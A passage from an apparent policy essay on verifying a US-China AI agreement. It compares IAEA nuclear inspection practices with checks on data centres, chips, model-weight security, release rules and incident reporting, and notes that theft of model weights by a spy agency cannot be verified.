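Nuclear inspectors start with a country's own list of its sites and materials, then look for mistakes or omissions. The same approach could work for AI data centres, as could several IAEA practices that Baker and colleagues describe, such as installing cameras that reveal tampering and checking a building's design for hidden rooms during construction. Staff from the company running the data centre could accompany the inspectors everywhere, as hosts have long done in nuclear arms control.

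The IAEA reports apparent violations but leaves the response to governments, which act mainly through the UN Security Council. China and the United States can both veto action there, so a US-China agreement would need another remedy, such as the strong clause's suspension of testing exchanges.

Nuclear inspectors can also measure things that AI inspectors can't. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron readings to tell missile types apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where experts have no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. There is also no instrument that can detect from outside a building whether it contains a stolen model.

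Inspectors also can't account for copies of a model the way they account for plutonium. They can weigh plutonium to see whether any is missing, but checking every copy in a developer's register would not reveal an unlisted one.

Chips resemble nuclear material much more than model weights do. People can count them, only a few factories make the most advanced ones, and they need power and cooling. Nuclear verification methods would therefore help more with an agreement to limit computing than with one to stop criminals from copying weights.

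Even nuclear inspectors have missed undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq was secretly trying to make more elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in.

### Whether parallel measures need checking

People who favour parallel measures can reply that these checks are unnecessary, because a government that protects models for its own benefit has little reason to cheat.

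Poor security at a Chinese company would be no reason for American companies to weaken the protection of their own model weights. It would still help Washington to know about it, because it could then warn American banks and hospitals or offer Beijing advice. Audit summaries and staged thefts should be enough, and Chinese inspectors wouldn't need to enter an American company.

The reply is weaker for release and customer rules, because obeying them can cost a company business. A developer that delays a dangerous model would want to know that its competitors were waiting too. Anyone can check the date of a public release and test the model afterwards. A company's checks on its customers are harder to observe, but test purchases would catch a careless company.

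Incident reports mainly benefit the government that receives them, so a country acting only for its own benefit might send none. The receiving government can't check in advance that the other will report, but it can sometimes find out later that it didn't. For example, if criminals use a stolen American model to attack a Chinese power company, investigators may later find out when the developer learned of the theft. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a failure to report as a possible sign that a government was complicit. That seems risky, because the developer may not have told its government. Washington and Beijing could at least require each developer to keep dated records of what it knew.

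The reply doesn't work for a promise not to steal models. A government gains from a successful theft even if the other side behaves perfectly, so it has no selfish reason to stop. This promise would need checking more than any other, yet none of the methods described here could show that a spy agency doesn't have a stolen copy.
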